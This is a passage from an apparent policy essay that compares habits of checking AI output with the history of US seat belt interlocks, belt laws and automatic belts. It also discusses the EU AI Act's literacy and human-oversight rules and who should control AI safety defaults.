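The rest of the support comes from historical parallels, such as the QWERTY keyboard, early social media and the habit of constantly looking at one's phone. These all lasted, but habits that people dropped easily would not be on such a list. QWERTY is also a poor parallel for a person's own checking, because changing keyboard layouts means learning to type again, whereas anyone who knows how to check a quotation can start doing so at once. The parallel fits organisations better, because a firm that has dismissed its proofreaders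 would have to hire new ones to bring back the old checks.

There is reason to expect habits of checking to become somewhat fixed, since people who seldom check see few errors and so have little reason to check more. But Claude Code's more experienced users supervised the agent differently from beginners, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that these habits can change within months.

An employer could test whether early habits last by randomly giving half of its new staff the price-list setting for their first three months. It would then give everyone the same settings and count how many quotations each group checks over the next year. A lasting difference would mean that early habits had persisted, while one that faded within weeks would mean that the first months were not decisive.

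### How Americans came to wear seat belts

The record is much longer for seat belts in the United States, where governments have tried to make wearing them a habit through devices, laws and automatic equipment.

From January 1968, federal rules required lap and shoulder belts in the front of every new car, but few people wore them. Early advertising campaigns did little to change this, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) turned to technology. It first accepted a buzzer and a warning light, but drivers got around these by tying a knot in the belt or fastening it behind their backs.

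NHTSA required 1974 models to have an ignition interlock, which kept the car from starting until people in the front seats had pulled out or fastened their belts. In a study of 19 cities, about 67% of drivers of 1974 models wore belts, compared with 28% of drivers of 1973 models. Another study found 59% and 28%.

Many drivers disconnected the interlock, and many complained. Congress responded in 1974 by ending the requirement after one year. It also barred NHTSA from requiring any warning buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds, though this was a milder measure, and did not relax these limits until 2012. The short reminder still allowed made little difference. Among people driving rental cars out of Phoenix airport, 13.1% of those with the reminder wore belts, compared with 12.8% of those without it.

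NHTSA funded only one comparison of the devices before it required the seat belt interlock. About a third of the drivers in that study said they would disconnect the device in their own cars, so NHTSA could have anticipated problems. The study used rental cars, in which buzzers and interlocks both roughly doubled seat belt use. But another study found that the buzzer had no significant effect in people's own cars, probably because people are more willing to tamper with a car they own. Experiments on AI defaults may mislead in the same way if participants can't change the settings or have no reason to.

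There is little evidence that the interlock created a lasting habit of wearing belts. Automotive Fleet's *Seat Belt Usage Down* (1977) reported on about 54,000 drivers in 11 cities. Of those in 1974 models, 29.2% wore belts, compared with 19.8% in new 1977 models. Interlocks that still worked could explain the whole gap, though habit may explain part of it. If one interlock in five still worked and 67% of those drivers wore belts, while the other drivers of 1974 models wore them at the 1977 models' rate, the average would be 0.2 × 67% + 0.8 × 19.8%, or 29.2%.

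The table shows how many people wore belts in cars of all ages.

| Year | Wearing belts | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| **1971** | About 17% | New cars had belts |
| **1974** | Over 20% | New cars had interlocks |
| **1976–77** | About 18% | Congress had ended the interlock rule |
| **1979** | 10.9% | – |
| **1981–82** | 11.4% | – |
| **1984** | 14% | New York passed the first state belt law |
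| **Late 1985** | 23.3% | – |
| **1992** | 62% | 42 states had belt laws |
| **1993** | 66% | – |
| **1994** | 58% | A new national survey began |
| **2002** | 75% | Every state but New Hampshire had a law for adults |
| **2012** | 86.1% | – |
| **2025** | 91.3% | – |

The figures up to 1982 come from Phillips's *Restraint System Usage in the Traffic Population* (1983), those for 1984 and 1992 from the Transportation Research Board, and the 1993 figure from the Los Angeles Times' *Survey Shows Seat Belt Use Has Increased to Record 66%* (1993). The latest two come from NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026), and the rest from earlier NHTSA publications. Some of these surveys covered drivers in a few cities and others covered front-seat passengers across the country, so small changes mean little. The apparent fall in 1994 coincides with the new survey.

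Seat belt use in the United States rose from 14% to 62% in the eight years after New York passed its law requiring belts. Americans had ignored their belts for two decades, but most of them still started wearing them. This counts against the idea that early habits can't be reversed, though the change took laws in nearly every state. Enforcement mattered too. In 2002, belt use was 80% in states where the police could stop a car for a belt violation alone, and 69% in the others.

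By 2025, that gap had shrunk to about three percentage points (91.9% and 88.7%). In the states with weaker laws or none, belt use is now more than six times the national rate of 1984. The threat of being stopped can't explain this increase. Habit and social expectations probably contribute, as do more comfortable belts and the longer reminders that Ford introduced in some model-year 2000 cars.

Nobody knows how many people would keep doing what the laws require if the laws disappeared, but data on motorcycle helmet use suggest that many might stop. In 1980–82, Phillips found that 92.9% of motorcyclists wore helmets in cities with helmet laws, compared with 42.9% in cities with limited laws or none.

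### Equipment that works by itself

Some carmakers fitted shoulder belts that moved into place automatically. Phillips observed 366 cars with automatic belts, and 84.7% of their drivers were wearing them, compared with 11.9% of drivers with ordinary lap and shoulder belts. People who bought cars with automatic belts probably cared more about safety than most people. Volkswagen offered automatic belts on its Rabbit, and even drivers of Rabbits with ordinary belts wore them 28% of the time. But the buyers' concern for safety can explain only part of the difference.

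Many automatic seat belt systems still had a lap belt that people had to fasten by hand, and they often didn't. In a crash, someone wearing only the shoulder belt could slide underneath it. AI defaults could leave a similar gap. A programmer whose agent runs in auto mode may stop reading the finished code because she thinks the classifier handles safety, although it was never meant to find ordinary bugs.

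Airbags work without anyone having to do anything, and Congress eventually made them compulsory. But they work best with seat belts, so people still needed the habit of wearing one. In 2024, about 9% of people in front seats were not wearing belts, but they made up 39.7% of those who died in daytime crashes. Some of that difference is because people who don't wear belts also take more risks on the road.

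### Where the comparison with AI fails

Researchers collected most of these figures by standing at traffic lights and looking for shoulder belts. The police and a driver's children can also see whether the driver is wearing one. Few people see a colleague check an AI's output, so checking is harder to copy and enforce than wearing a seat belt.

Checking AI output is less uniform than fastening a seat belt, which takes a few seconds and is the same in every car. Checking may take minutes or hours, and it requires different skills for a price, a contract and a computer program. Drivers should also wear a belt on every trip, whereas people should check AI output only where errors are likely or harmful, which is harder to put into a law or a slogan.

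The value of a seat belt changes little from year to year, so a campaign could repeat the same message for decades. Seat belt use took eight years to rise from 14% to 62%. If a new AI model took the lead every seven weeks, the leading model would change about 60 times in that period. Some AI defaults can keep up with such changes because a company can update its software overnight. But the company can remove a safeguard just as quickly, whereas an airbag stays in place for the life of the car.

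### Teaching people or designing systems

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has one rule about teaching people to use AI and another about designing AI so people can oversee it. Each rule applies to providers, who develop AI systems, or to deployers, who use them at work. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, changed the status of both rules in July 2026.

Article 4 of the AI Act covers AI literacy, which the Act defines as the skills and knowledge people need to make informed use of AI and to be aware of its risks. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the old and new wording. Previously, providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a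 particular level. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

The duty is weaker than before, but AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), from a German learning platform, stresses that it is still mandatory. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls it an obligation of means, which requires organisations to make an effort but not to achieve a result. The office-equipment firm could probably comply by running a suitable course, even if its staff checked no more quotations afterwards than before. Deployers' duties also exclude purely personal use, so nobody has to train a patient who asks a chatbot about a test result.

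Article 14 covers only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers to design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, stay aware of the temptation to rely on them too much, override their output and stop them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

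| | Article 4 | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| **Requires** | Measures to support AI literacy | Design that lets a person oversee the system |
| **Covers** | Providers and deployers of AI systems generally | Providers of high-risk systems |
| **Status in late 2026** | In force, with weaker wording | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

For most high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes human oversight possible but doesn't make anyone carry it out. In this it resembles the rule that put seat belts in cars. Only 1% to 6% of drivers of 1968 to 1971 models wore both the required lap and shoulder belts. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 is closer to an interlock, which keeps a car from starting until the belt is fastened. With some exceptions, at least two qualified people must separately confirm an identification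 before anyone acts on it.

Each article is less useful without the other. An override button is little use to a recruiter who can't tell when a ranking of candidates is wrong, and even good training doesn't help much if the system hides how it ranked them. Employers in Europe must already teach their staff about AI, but because of the delay, providers don't yet have to build high-risk systems so that staff can use this training.

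### Who should set the defaults?

The company that makes an AI system usually knows the most about its errors, but it also benefits when people use the system more. Employers know how a mistake would harm them but may care less about how it would harm a customer. Lawmakers answer to voters but act slowly and know little about any particular product. Users know their own work, but many of them turn off safeguards that protect other people.

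Who should control a default depends mostly on who bears the harm when the AI is wrong. If a man asks a chatbot for a soup recipe, a mistake affects only him and his guests, so he should be able to turn off any warning. When a clerk sends a wrong quotation, the customer may be harmed, so the employer has good reason to take the choice away from the clerk. When a lawyer files an invented case, she harms her client and wastes the court's time, so judges and legislators can fairly overrule both her and her firm.

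Even a body with clear authority to set a default needs people to accept that default. NHTSA had legal authority to require the seat-belt interlock, but lost it within a year because drivers hated the device. In a 1978 national survey, Americans preferred automatic crash protection by about two to one over policies that forced them to wear belts. AI users might likewise accept a classifier that works in the background more readily than a screen that makes them stop. But background protection is harder to notice, judge or object to.

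Companies will try to influence whether safety depends on defaults or on what users learn to do. In 1984, the US government required carmakers to phase in automatic protection, but offered to drop the requirement if states with belt laws covered two-thirds of the population. The car industry then lobbied hard for belt laws, which made drivers responsible for buckling up instead of making carmakers change their cars. The laws still saved many lives. AI companies may similarly prefer rules that tell users to check over rules that make the companies build better checks.

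A company could earn more trust in its defaults by publishing the evidence behind them. When it removes a prompt, it could report how many harmful actions users caught with the prompt, how many the replacement catches, and what both miss. Anthropic published much of this for auto mode, but it ran the tests itself. Independent researchers would need access to the same records to find out whether the default serves users or mainly the company.
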